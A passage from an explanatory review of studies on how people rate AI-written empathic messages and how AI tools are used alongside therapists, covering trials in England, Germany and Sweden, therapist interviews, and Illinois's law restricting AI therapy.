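The AI's texts were rated higher on quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy, whatever the label. The two sources did not differ significantly on emotional empathy. The labels had no significant effect on any of the four ratings.

The label may still have made a difference. In all eight comparisons in the table, the AI label goes with the lower score. The gaps are small, between 0.04 and 0.22 points, and they are not independent, because the same people gave all the ratings. But Festor and colleagues set a strict threshold for significance, and their test could easily have missed a small effect. They also had to exclude 288 of the original 931 participants, who could not remember at the end what they had been told about the author.

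So they ran a second experiment, with 500 participants, and repeated the label on every page next to an icon of people or a robot. This time the AI label lowered ratings for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 and for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08. Both drops were smaller than the lead the AI's texts still had in quality (4.05 against 3.46) and cognitive empathy (4.17 against 3.50).

Outside a laboratory, readers usually know whether advice comes from an AI or a human. When readers in the first experiment knew the source, they rated the AI's advice higher on quality (3.91 to 3.64) but lower on emotional empathy (3.23 to 3.46). Someone who wants to know what to do about a failing relationship might reasonably prefer the AI, but she might not if she wants sympathy.

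### What could explain the difference

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Rubin and colleagues kept the writer constant and varied the label, so their main comparison could not show whether an AI writes better than people do. Festor and colleagues varied both the writer and the label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong, Amit Goldenberg, Michael Inzlicht and Perry published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science* in July 2026, describes two opposing effects. People rate an AI's language as more empathetic than human language, but they rate any text as less empathetic if they think an AI wrote it. Which effect is stronger depends on how good the human writers are and how much the label matters to the reader.

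The label effect was plainly larger in the studies by Rubin and colleagues, perhaps because their participants received a reply to something that had happened to them, while participants in the relationship experiments judged advice meant for somebody else. The second design was the most common among the 23 studies that Ong and his co-authors reviewed, according to a *Teaching* column in APS Observer. An onlooker can easily admit that a machine has given a stranger good advice, but a person who has just described her own divorce may want whoever answers to care about it.

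Another experiment with onlookers fits this explanation. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare replies to other people's experiences. The participants preferred the AI's replies to those of trained crisis responders, and they preferred AI replies even when they knew who had written each reply.

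But onlookers can also care a lot about the label. PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine wrote the text* describes a study in which human therapy transcripts scored much higher once readers knew the true sources. Readers then rated the human text higher on factual correctness as well as empathy. Perhaps people hold therapy to a different standard from a friend's advice about a break-up.

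Festor and colleagues offer two further plausible explanations. They measured each kind of empathy with a single question, which is less precise than the longer questionnaire Rubin and colleagues used, and their human-sounding texts may have lacked whatever usually puts readers off AI prose. They also suggest that the label effect may be fading as people get used to AI. Zhao's replication counts against this, because in late 2025, after Festor and colleagues had collected their data, it found a label effect at least as large as the original one.

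The reviewers attribute the label effect to people's general distrust of new technology and their belief that AI cannot feel or care, which makes its warm words seem deceptive. General distrust should lower every rating by about the same amount, whereas a belief that AI can't feel should mainly lower the ratings for shared feeling and care. The evidence favours the second explanation, since Rubin and colleagues found hardly any label effect for replies that stressed understanding, and in the second relationship experiment the label significantly reduced emotional but not cognitive empathy.

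Knowing that no person is on the other end can also be a relief. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people were less afraid of being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a human, and that this improved their well-being. They asked about minor unpleasant experiences, but a patient who is ashamed of skipping her exercises might still find it easier to admit this to a machine.

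### Choosing one and rating the other higher

The "paradox" in the review is that people still choose human empathy even when they rate the AI's more highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies in which participants repeatedly chose a human or an AI to respond to them. All the labels were true. In the first three studies, participants imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They chose the human in 57 to 62 per cent of cases, but rated the AI's replies more highly.

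In the fourth study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each. They picked a human 58 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the chosen responder, either another person or ChatGPT, write real replies to one or two of the situations. The AI's replies still scored about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making people feel heard. So people can rate AI replies about their own troubles more highly even when they know an AI wrote them, which counts somewhat against the idea that only onlookers do.

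There are two reasons for caution about these ratings. People rated an AI reply only when they had asked for one, and they may have asked when they expected an AI to do well. The AI's lead also depended a lot on how good the human writers were. In the second study, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, and the AI led by about 0.8 points. In the third, the researchers used replies that earlier raters had found highly empathetic, along with some from trained crisis responders, and the lead shrank to about 0.2. A good therapist might well be rated above the AI, particularly one who has known the patient for months.

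### Empathy as a promise about the future

In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry argues that someone might choose the reply they will probably like less because people learn from empathy what to expect in the future. If a colleague stays an hour after work to hear about your mother's illness, you value the comfort that evening, but you also learn that he will probably help when things get worse. You update your view of how close the two of you are and what you can expect from him.

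Spending an hour writing a kind message is evidence that the writer cares, because someone who didn't care would be unlikely to give up the hour. Biologists and economists call this a costly signal. If AI can produce the same words at the press of a button, people who don't care can send them too, and the words are no longer evidence of caring. On this account, AI help can make a message less valuable even when the message itself is just as good.

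Perry's proposal explains why people think less of a real person's message when they suspect AI helped write it. It also explains why someone might wait for a human who will read their story but not answer, since reading still takes that person time. Perry's (2026) conference talk, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, also described experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. People reported more empathy, support and trust when they perceived more human effort.

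Wenger and colleagues' results on effort fit less well. They too found that replies seemed more empathetic when people thought more effort had gone into them, and in two of the studies this link was clearly stronger for human replies. But in all four studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, although they knew it was an AI. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may not have considered that writing takes it no effort. Either way, people don't seem to judge very carefully how much effort a message took, and may simply take a full and attentive reply as a sign of effort.

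Another difficulty is that most of these experiments involve strangers who will never meet again, so there is no future relationship for the signal to predict. Perry could reply that people respond to strangers out of habits they formed with friends and family, which seems likely. If so, the experiments would underestimate the effect in therapy, where the patient needs to know whether the therapist will still be paying attention in three months.

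The psychologist Mark Thornton asks why the AI's replies do so well. His article *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (March 2026) compares them to the "wisdom of the crowd". The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* retells his example of the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1906 collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an animal at a livestock fair. The guesses varied widely, but their average was remarkably close to the truth because the errors cancelled out. A language model has learned from an enormous number of people comforting one another, and its reply is something like their average, without any one person's clumsy joke or badly timed advice. Thornton concludes that we are getting "a synthesis of human empathy" and should not credit the machine with superhuman compassion.

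The analogy is helpful but limited, because an animal has a true weight for the guesses to centre on, while there is no single right thing to say to a widow. Averaging should remove blunders, but also the occasional remark that only someone who knew her husband could make. If Thornton is right, AI replies should do best against quick messages from strangers, which most of the experiments use as the comparison, and worst against messages from someone who knows the person well.

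Thornton and Perry can both be right, since he explains why the words are good and she explains why that may not be enough. Together, their explanations would account for the two effects in Ong's review. Thornton also compares AI empathy to a placebo and argues that even a clear benefit might not justify using it. This argument goes beyond the experiments, which measure only how people react.

### Helping a human find the words

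One compromise is for a human to write the message with an AI's help. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support*, tested this in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They built a system called HAILEY for TalkLife, a website where people without professional training support one another. HAILEY used the original post and the supporter's draft to suggest sentences to insert or replace. If someone wrote "Don't worry!" to a person under stress at work, it might suggest replacing that with "It must be a real struggle!" The supporter could accept, rework or ignore the suggestion.

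The researchers randomly assigned 300 TalkLife supporters to write with or without HAILEY. Both groups first had a short lesson in empathy, and each person then answered ten real posts. For safety, the researchers ran the experiment outside the live website and removed posts about suicide and self-harm.

Other TalkLife users compared the replies and found the ones written with HAILEY more empathetic in 47 per cent of cases, the unaided ones more empathetic in 37 per cent, and the two equal in the rest. A program that scored empathy from 0 to 6 gave the replies written with HAILEY an average of 1.77 and the unaided ones 1.48, a difference of almost 20 per cent. Both averages are low for that scale. The human judgements are probably the better evidence, and they show a modest improvement.

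The 91 participants who said they found it hard to write supportive replies gained the most. Their average score rose by about 39 per cent, from 1.25 without HAILEY to 1.74 with it, almost matching that of people who had no such difficulty. Fewer than 3 per cent relied on the system entirely, consulting it every time and always using what it offered, though about two thirds used its suggestions directly when they consulted it.

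HAILEY improved the wording of replies and left a human in charge of them, but Sharma and colleagues measured only the empathy that the replies expressed. For ethical reasons, they did not ask the people who had written the posts how they felt about the replies, or how they would feel if they learned that software had supplied the best line. One supporter complained that the suggestions were repeatedly worded as if "I've been through the same thing". A supporter who accepted such a suggestion without having had that experience would have told a distressed stranger something untrue to sound more empathetic.

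Koko, another peer-support service, tried a similar idea on its live platform in October 2022, letting users generate replies with GPT-3 that they could edit, send or reject. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that the test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. In January 2023 co-founder Rob Morris said on Twitter that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones, and that response times had halved, to well under a minute. But he added, in a tweet quoted in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), that the approach "didn't work" once people learned that a machine had helped write the messages.

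Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without telling them, and were outraged. Morris then told Gizmodo that by "people" he had meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the system to users when they joined and that each assisted message carried the note "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". The company had stopped the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile". No ethics board had reviewed the test, and the law did not require a review.

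If Morris's later account is correct, Koko's users saw the note and still gave the messages high ratings. That is closer to evidence against the claim Koko is often cited to prove, that patients reject AI empathy once they find out about it. The staff disliked the messages because they had read a great many and begun to recognise the formula. This fits Thornton's idea of an average quite well, since a typical kind reply may be pleasant at first but tiresome after many repetitions. But Morris's account is the only source, and users may not have read the note, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

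### AI help from a therapist

People may expect more from a professional than from peer supporters, who are amateurs. In August 2026, Sidney Shaw and Darin Bell published a survey of 201 American adults about a therapist who used AI to improve what he or she said to patients.

 Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* gives the results. Participants read descriptions of therapy by live telehealth or by text and rated how acceptable each was, from 1 to 7:

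| Description of the therapy | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| No AI | 6.57 |
| Therapist uses AI openly, text | 3.68 |
| Therapist uses AI openly, telehealth | 3.48 |
| Therapist uses AI secretly, telehealth | 1.92 |
| Therapist uses AI secretly, text | 1.77 |

Open use of AI lowered the therapy's acceptability rating by about three points, from almost fully acceptable to slightly below the middle of the scale. Secret use lowered it by about 4.7 points, to near the bottom. Participants' willingness to continue with the therapy followed a similar pattern. Results were similar across demographic groups and levels of therapy experience, although people familiar with therapeutic chatbots minded open use slightly less. Shaw and Bell conclude that transparency "may be necessary but insufficient" to keep people's confidence in the therapy.

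These effects are much larger than the label effect in Rubin's studies, which was under one point out of ten in Zhao's replication. Part of the reason is probably that Shaw and Bell's participants judged the idea of a therapist who uses AI, without a helpful message to weigh against it. Wenger's studies show that people can turn down an AI and still like what it writes, so a low score for the idea does not mean that patients would feel worse after a real session. Some participants may also have been thinking about privacy, since a program that improves the dialogue has to process what the patient says.

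The vignette study has other limits. The participants came from the general public, and people who are looking for a therapist, or have spent six months on a waiting list, might be more tolerant. No participant had a relationship with the therapist, and having one could make AI help either easier to forgive or more of a betrayal. Real patients do not know about secret use unless it comes out, so the ratings for secret use roughly indicate the harm discovery might do, but give little information about patients who never find out. The survey also left out other uses of AI, such as transcribing notes, so it does not show that people reject AI everywhere in a clinic.

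Even allowing generously for all this, a therapist has reason to hesitate before using AI to write to patients. Suppose a patient writes late at night that she can't see the point of going on with the treatment. Her therapist is tired, drafts two flat sentences, and has an AI turn them into a warm and perceptive reply. The patient feels understood, and takes the reply as evidence about her therapist. If she later learns how he wrote it, she may trust him less, even though the AI improved the message. She may wonder whether he understood her at all, whether he cared enough to find his own words, and why he didn't tell her. These doubts correspond to the three grounds for trust in the model of Mayer and colleagues: ability, benevolence and integrity.

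Telling the patient about the AI in advance would protect the therapist's integrity, but the survey suggests that it would still do him some harm. The amount of harm may depend on what she thinks the AI replaced. A therapist who spends twenty minutes with an AI because he wants to get a reply right makes more effort than one who quickly writes two sentences alone. On Perry's account, the patient should value that effort if she knows about it. A useful experiment would test whether a note that describes the effort does less damage than one that only mentions the AI.

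Another option is to use AI for practice rather than for writing the message. About 70 per cent of the HAILEY trial participants who gave their views felt more confident about supporting others afterwards, and one had noticed a habit of jumping to suggestions before showing any empathy. A therapist can learn about such habits from an AI and then write to patients in his own words.

Therapists who write every message themselves could still be suspected of using AI. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Perry's warning that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow", because people may begin to assume that every message comes from a machine. If they do, these therapists would also lose some of their patients' trust, and they could not easily prove that the words were their own.

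## AI used alongside therapists in England and Germany

AI can also help therapists without writing anything the patient reads. Researchers in England and Germany have built tools that help clinicians decide, before treatment starts, which therapy a patient should get and how much of it, and notice during treatment if it isn't working. They tried these tools in working clinics and measured whether patients got better, which is a more demanding test than asking how empathetic a message sounds.

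### Choosing between brief and intensive therapy

The National Health Service (NHS) in England treats depression and anxiety through a programme now called NHS Talking Therapies, which gets over a million referrals a year. It normally uses "stepped care", in which most patients start with a brief treatment such as guided self-help, with up to eight half-hour sessions. Patients who are still unwell afterwards can move on to intensive therapy of up to twenty one-hour sessions. Stepped care saves therapists' time, but some patients spend weeks on a treatment that was never likely to be enough for them.

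Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, tested a program that tries to pick out these patients at the start. They recruited patients in four services in northern England between August 2018 and February 2019, so their AI is much simpler than today's language models. It works like this:

1. A clinician interviews the patient by telephone for about forty minutes. She enters scores for depression, anxiety, difficulties in daily life and personality traits, along with the patient's employment status and ethnicity.
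2. A formula turns these into the probability that the patient's depression and anxiety will fully remit after treatment. The researchers had fitted it to the records of earlier patients.
3. If the outlook is poor, the program classes the patient as "complex" and recommends intensive therapy. It classes everyone else as "standard" and recommends brief treatment, with the option of more later.
4. Fixed rules override this for conditions such as post-traumatic stress disorder, which the service treats only with intensive therapy.
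5. The clinician discusses the recommendation with the patient, and they settle on a treatment together.

A person collects the information and a formula combines it, an approach that Meehl's findings broadly support. The person who listens on the telephone does not later give the therapy, so the patient has to build a relationship with someone new anyway.

The researchers randomly assigned thirty clinicians, not individual patients, so that no clinician would learn the program's logic from one patient and apply it to the next. Fifteen clinicians saw the recommendations, while the other fifteen entered the same data, saw no recommendation and followed stepped care. The two groups assessed a total of 951 patients who went on to treatment.

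A patient counted as improved if their score on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by at least six points and ended below ten, the usual cut-off for a clinical problem. Among patients who started at or above the cut-off, 264 of 505 (52.3 per cent) improved in the group with recommendations, compared with 134 of 297 (45.1 per cent) in the other group. The difference of 7.2 percentage points means roughly one more patient improved for every 14 assessed with the program.

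That estimate is uncertain. After adjusting for how depressed patients were at the start, Delgadillo and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.40, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.04 to 1.87. Applied to the comparison group's 45.1 per cent, that interval gives a benefit of between about 1 and 15 percentage points. The researchers measured each patient at the last session attended, which tended to come later in the group with more intensive therapy, and did not follow anyone up after that.

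### Better judgement or more therapy?

It is tempting to conclude that the program helped clinicians judge who needed what. The other results make this doubtful:

| | With recommendations | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Received intensive therapy | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Improved on depression, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Improved on depression, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |
| Improved on anxiety | 49.4% | 46.2% |

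Patients in the first group were almost twice as likely to get intensive therapy. If more therapy helps most people, giving intensive therapy to an extra quarter of patients at random would probably improve results too. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that services with more intensive therapy tend to have better outcomes. To tell whether the formula or the extra therapy improved results, they would have needed a third group that got the same amount of intensive therapy, allocated without the formula.

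The researchers had expected the gain to come from complex cases, since those were the patients the formula was meant to find, but it was statistically significant only in standard cases. The program may still help complex patients, because there were only 225 of them and the interval for their odds ratio ran from 0.70 to 2.35, which includes the 1.50 found for standard cases. But the result gives little support to the theory behind the program.

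Some of the standard cases may also have benefited from more therapy. Only 160 of the 583 patients in the first group were complex, but 286 started with intensive therapy, so at least 126 standard cases did too. The fixed rules are probably the reason for many of these. If so, the program may help partly by applying existing guidelines consistently, which a checklist might also do. However, Delgadillo and colleagues think patients with anxiety disorders received similar treatment in both groups, and they offer this as the reason results for anxiety did not differ significantly.

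Which explanation is right matters more to a health service than to a patient who recovers, because the new approach cost about £105 more per patient and intensive therapy needs therapists. A service with a fixed number of therapists could not double its intensive therapy without making some people wait longer, and the trial did not measure the effect on people still waiting.

The Health Research Authority's *StratCare Trial 2* describes one of two newer English trials, a larger test of the same approach with 1,252 patients. The researchers will contact the patients after 6, 12 and 18 months. Recruitment was still open in August 2026, according to TrialX's *StratCare Trial 2*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The trial should show whether the benefit lasts, but it again compares the program with ordinary stepped care, so the extra therapy could still explain the result.

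The other trial avoids this problem. ISRCTN's *TherapyMatch-D* (2023), an entry in a British trial registry, describes a program that recommends either cognitive behavioural therapy or counselling to patients who will have intensive therapy either way. An earlier study of past patients suggested that the choice matters for about 30 per cent of them, and that those patients were twice as likely to recover if they got the better match. Enrolment ended in May 2026, and the researchers expect to finish in February 2028. The trial is a pilot with about 64 patients per group in the main analysis, so a real benefit could be hard to detect.

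### What a 90 per cent match says about who decided

In the 2021 trial, 523 of the 583 patients assessed with the program (89.7 per cent) got the treatment it recommended. Clinicians in the comparison group couldn't see the recommendation, but their choices still matched it for 63.3 per cent of patients. Assuming the two groups were otherwise similar, the recommendation seems to have changed the treatment of roughly 26 in every 100 patients, and clinicians would have chosen the same treatment anyway for most of the rest.

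Much of the 63 per cent is coincidence, because people choosing between only two options will often agree by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.22 without the recommendation and 0.81 with it. Clinicians chose quite differently from the formula on their own, and changed their choices a great deal once they could see its recommendation.

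This could be automation bias or a sensible response to good advice, and the match rate would be the same in either case. The clinicians could depart from the recommendation and did so for 60 patients, so the arrangement meets the definition of decision support. We would want to know why they departed from it and whether those patients did better or worse than the program would have predicted. In StratCare Trial 2, clinicians will record a reason for each departure, and researchers will ask them about recommendations they thought clinically inappropriate.

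The design of the first trial also gave clinicians some reason to follow the recommendation. Doing so counted as adherence to the method under test, so a high match rate was a sign of success. Patients had a say too, and someone who hears that she qualifies for twenty hours of therapy rather than four may readily agree.

The program may also have replaced a second human opinion. Clinicians in stepped care often consult a supervisor or colleague before deciding on a treatment. Those with the program assessed 583 patients in the same weekly hours in which the others assessed 368, and Delgadillo and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer such consultations. A clinician was still involved in each decision, but may not have heard from a colleague who might have disagreed.

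The trial provides little evidence about patients' trust. Patients knew that a computer system would inform the recommendation, but not how the decision process in their group worked. About 31 per cent of each group dropped out of treatment, so the program at least did not make patients more likely to leave.

### Advice during therapy in Trier

Psychologists at Trier University in Germany built the Trier Treatment Navigator, a system that keeps advising the therapist after treatment has begun. According to *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023), it shows therapists possible problem areas at the start, such as a risk of suicide or low expectations of treatment. It also shows how the patient's risk of dropping out compares with the clinic's average.

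It also recommends whether the therapist should spend the first ten sessions mainly on solving problems, mainly on the patient's motivation, or on a mixture of the two. The system searches the clinic's records for the most similar past patients, calculates how well each strategy worked for them, and shows the results as a graph.

From then on, patients fill in a short questionnaire at every session. The therapist sees each patient's symptoms plotted against the course that similar patients took, and a warning appears if the patient is doing much worse. Other warnings cover areas such as motivation or the therapeutic alliance (the bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks). Clicking on one brings up worksheets and videos for dealing with the problem, though the therapist is free to ignore all of this.

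In *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy*, Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022) tested the system with 538 patients. Therapists could use it for 335 of them, chosen at random, but not for the other 203. When therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions, results were modestly better, with an effect size of about 0.3.

People usually quote this figure, but it does not come from the random assignment, which only determined which patients' therapists had access to the system. The therapists then decided whether to follow its recommendations. For example, the system might recommend problem-solving for a man who keeps missing sessions, but his therapist gives up on it and works on his motivation instead. If he does badly, his result makes ignoring the recommendation look worse, although the missed sessions may have caused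 both the change of strategy and the poor result.

*Randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effects of personalized prediction and adaptation* (Lutz, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2017), a study protocol published before the results, describes a trial of the effect of giving therapists feedback. The trial found no overall benefit in that randomised comparison. One possible reason is that the same therapists treated patients in both groups. This stops a few gifted therapists from skewing the comparison, but a therapist who learns something from the warnings about one patient may use it with another whose data she can't see.

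Patients' outcomes were also related to their therapists' confidence in the feedback and attitudes toward it, and the feedback was more closely linked to improvement when therapists found it useful. A therapist who thinks the graphs are useless will presumably not act on them. But these attitudes weren't randomly assigned either, and a therapist may come to like a system because it keeps showing that her patient is getting better.

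Lutz and his colleagues conclude that clinics should train therapists to use such systems, but warn against following the suggestions blindly. These aims are in tension, because training that makes therapists more confident in the system will help only if they can still tell when it is wrong. A trial that counts how often therapists follow the suggestions does not measure this ability.

Evidence from other studies suggests that the warnings are more useful than the lack of an overall effect implies. Lutz and colleagues cite over forty randomised trials of feedback on patients' progress. The latest reviews put its average benefit at about 0.15, and at 0.17 to 0.29 for patients who were not responding to treatment. The effect is small, but the feedback costs little and adds to therapy that already works. It may help that therapists learn something new from a symptom chart, whereas following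 a recommended strategy can mean changing their minds.

Recommendations may also be worth giving only when one option clearly stands out. In a German study that Lutz and colleagues describe, patients who happened to receive the type of therapy a model recommended did barely better overall (an effect size of 0.09), but the effect size was 0.33 for the half with the strongest recommendations. A system could give no recommendation when no option clearly stands out, as TherapyMatch-D does.

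Eberhardt and colleagues report that the Navigator now has separate versions for private practices and clinics. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned Swedish test of a similar idea, in which a program warns therapists supporting patients through online therapy which patients are at risk of treatment failure.

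### An app between group sessions

Cognitive behavioural therapy depends heavily on exercises that patients do at home, and many patients don't do them. The London company Limbic built a chatbot app, Limbic Care, to take patients through the exercises their therapist has set. Patients do them in conversation with the app, which ran on GPT-4 at the time, instead of on a worksheet. The therapist runs the sessions, and the app makes no recommendations about treatment, so it is not decision support.

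Habicht, Dina and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, followed 244 patients in eleven therapy groups that began between October 2023 and January 2024 in five NHS services. All could use the generative AI app. The 150 who did had a dropout rate 23 percentage points lower than the 94 who used only worksheets, and a recovery rate 25 points higher.

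These differences are far larger than any in the randomised trials in England or Trier, which is a reason to be suspicious of them. Patients chose whether to use the app, and those who did were probably keener on therapy homework than those who didn't. Therapists offered the app in the first session, so a patient who came once, disliked the therapy group and never returned had little chance to become a user, and would probably count as a dropout in the comparison group. Users and non-users had similar symptoms at the start, but they may not have been equally motivated.

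Habicht and colleagues also found that patients who completed more exercises in the app did better. But patients who stay in therapy have more weeks to complete exercises, so this link could appear even if the app did nothing. The share of users who worked on the material fell from 79 per cent in the first week to 19 per cent by the sixth.

Limbic paid for the study, and six of its seven authors were employees or paid consultants of the company. They themselves recommend a randomised trial. In a more recent study from the company, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) report that Limbic's AI agents scored higher than licensed therapists on a scale of therapeutic competence. The scale measures competence in a session, not recovery afterwards.

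A small randomised trial of another app, Wysa, suggests how much self-selection could matter. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* covers patients in London waiting for NHS therapy. Of 625 people invited, 99 agreed to take part and 76 entered the trial. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with the app and 2.59 without it. These results are not close to Limbic's, but 30 people dropped out, so the trial could have missed a real effect, and an app may do more for patients who also have a therapist.

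### AI feedback that a psychologist checks

The best recent evidence about AI working under a therapist's supervision comes from Sweden. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) ran a nine-week online course in which patients got written feedback on their homework about once a week. A human therapist wrote the feedback for some patients, while for others a language model drafted it and a licensed psychologist checked every message before it went out. The researchers also varied what they told patients about the source, so some were misinformed, a possibility all the patients had agreed to beforehand.

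Symptoms of social anxiety did not differ significantly between the 88 patients with AI feedback and the 88 with human feedback. The trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants across all its groups. It does not establish that the AI was as good, because it could not rule out a difference larger than 3.3 points on a 68-point scale, the researchers' limit for an acceptable difference.

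Before starting, patients found the treatment more credible when they imagined feedback from a human. But what the researchers told them about the source had no detectable effect on symptoms or the therapeutic alliance. This is more encouraging for therapists who use AI than Shaw and Bell's survey, in which people judged the mere idea harshly. At the end, only about a fifth of participants wanted to know who had written their feedback. Perhaps the source matters less to people once the treatment is helping, but homework comments in an online course are also very different from a close relationship with a therapist.

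The psychologist who reviewed the AI's messages changed none of them. The drafts may all have been good enough to send, which is compatible with the results, or the reviewer may have stopped looking for faults after the first few dozen. Either way, a human was technically in the loop and patients received exactly what the model had written. The review could still be worth having to catch a rare dangerous message, but it added no human empathy to the text.

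Companies have a strong incentive to reduce the human part further, and the last step would be a chatbot that treats patients alone. In a study from the digital therapy company ieso, Palmer and colleagues (2026) report that a programme combining AI with an average of 1.6 hours of clinician time per patient achieved results comparable to those of human-delivered care.

### What therapists trust AI to do

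For *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed eighteen American therapists in the first half of 2025. Most who used generative AI used it for background tasks such as drafting notes, making worksheets or translating a breathing exercise into Spanish. They were comfortable with this because mistakes were easy to spot and correct. Several would not use it for clinical reasoning. One used ChatGPT for brainstorming but would not ask it what was going wrong with a client, saying "I rely on people for that."

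These therapists mainly trusted themselves. They felt safe with AI as long as they wrote the prompts, checked the output and could delete it. In Baier's terms, they relied on AI as a tool and were confident in their own ability to supervise it. They were much less confident in clients or trainees who used AI, and half of them worried that clients would immerse themselves too deeply in it. Interviews cannot show how often experienced therapists catch an AI's mistakes, which would be useful to know.

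The therapists objected most strongly to AI that forms a bond with a client. But one saw an advantage in AI being outside the relationship between therapist and client. ChatGPT had told a client of hers to apologise to his roommate after an argument. She thought he might have been angry with her if she had suggested this herself, whereas there is little point in being angry with a computer.

The English clinicians accepted an AI's advice on the same kind of decision that the American therapists in Kuang and colleagues' study wanted to keep for themselves. The difference in settings helps explain this. The English clinicians were assessing strangers by telephone, using a formula built for one choice between two treatments. The American therapists were talking about general-purpose chatbots and clients they knew well. They were also a small group of volunteers, fourteen of whom had ten years'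 experience or less, so other therapists may have different views on which decisions to keep.

Some of the therapists' distrust concerned the companies and insurers behind the tools. One therapist let an AI program record sessions and write his notes because he could delete the transcript afterwards. He said he would stop trusting the program if the company removed that option, and he could imagine deletion becoming a "premium feature".

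## Chatbot therapy without a therapist, and the US states that forbid it

In August 2025, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law banning therapy by chatbot. Only licensed humans may provide therapy, and the law limits how much of it they may hand over to AI. Other states have since passed similar laws. Over the same period, researchers published trials in which people talked to a chatbot instead of a therapist, and many participants got better.

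### What Illinois allows

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy in the state, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also restricts the professionals, who may use AI for two kinds of work:

- **Administrative support**, such as scheduling, billing and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
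- **Supplementary support**, such as keeping therapy notes, finding referrals, or analysing anonymised data on clients' progress for the professional to review.

The professional remains fully responsible for whatever the AI produces. A therapist who records or transcribes a session and wants AI to help with the notes must first tell the client in writing about the AI and its purpose. The client must then consent in writing and can withdraw that consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The consent rule applies only to recorded or transcribed sessions, so a therapist who types up her own recollections and has an AI tidy them does not need consent under this Act, although confidentiality law still applies.

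Even a licensed professional may not let AI do any of four things:

1. Make independent therapeutic decisions.
2. Communicate directly with clients for a therapeutic purpose.
3. Produce treatment plans or recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved.
4. Detect emotions or mental states.

Illinois defines therapeutic communication broadly. The term includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress in a clinical or professional setting, so the state reserves expressing empathy there for humans. The Illinois General Assembly said the Act's purpose was to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy, and it counted unregulated AI systems among the unqualified providers. It did not base the restriction on a theory of what AI lacks. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators up to $10,000 per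 violation.

### A treatment plan drafted by AI

Suppose a therapist in Chicago sees a depressed man for the first time. She records the session with his written consent, and an AI uses the transcript to draft a plan of twelve weekly sessions that starts by getting him back to activities he has given up. She reads the draft, adds something about his drinking and approves it. This looks legal, because the AI has not talked to the client and the Act allows AI treatment plans that the professional has reviewed and approved. Programs that help clinicians choose between treatments, like the one in the English trial, would probably be legal for the same reasons.

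Small changes to the example make its legality doubtful. If the draft says that the man sounds hopeless and may be hiding how much he drinks, the AI has arguably detected a mental state, which is forbidden even if the therapist approves the draft. The AI could presumably record that he *said* he felt hopeless, since keeping notes is allowed. But it is hard to draft a sensible plan without inferring anything about the client's state of mind, so a strict reading of the fourth prohibition would forbid most of what the third permits. It would also stop a therapist from asking an AI for a second opinion on what her client is feeling, even though working out what people feel is the part of empathy that AI seems to do best.

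If the AI discusses the man's goals with him before the next appointment, the therapist has clearly broken the law, because the Act lists working with clients on their treatment plans as an example of therapeutic communication.

The Act does not define "review". A therapist could approve a draft after ten seconds, and it would be hard to prove that she had not reviewed it. In the Swedish trial of AI-written homework feedback, the psychologist checked every message and changed none. Illinois might not allow that arrangement. The Act permits AI to draft messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice, which suggests that AI cannot legally draft messages that do contain such advice, even if a human approves and sends them.

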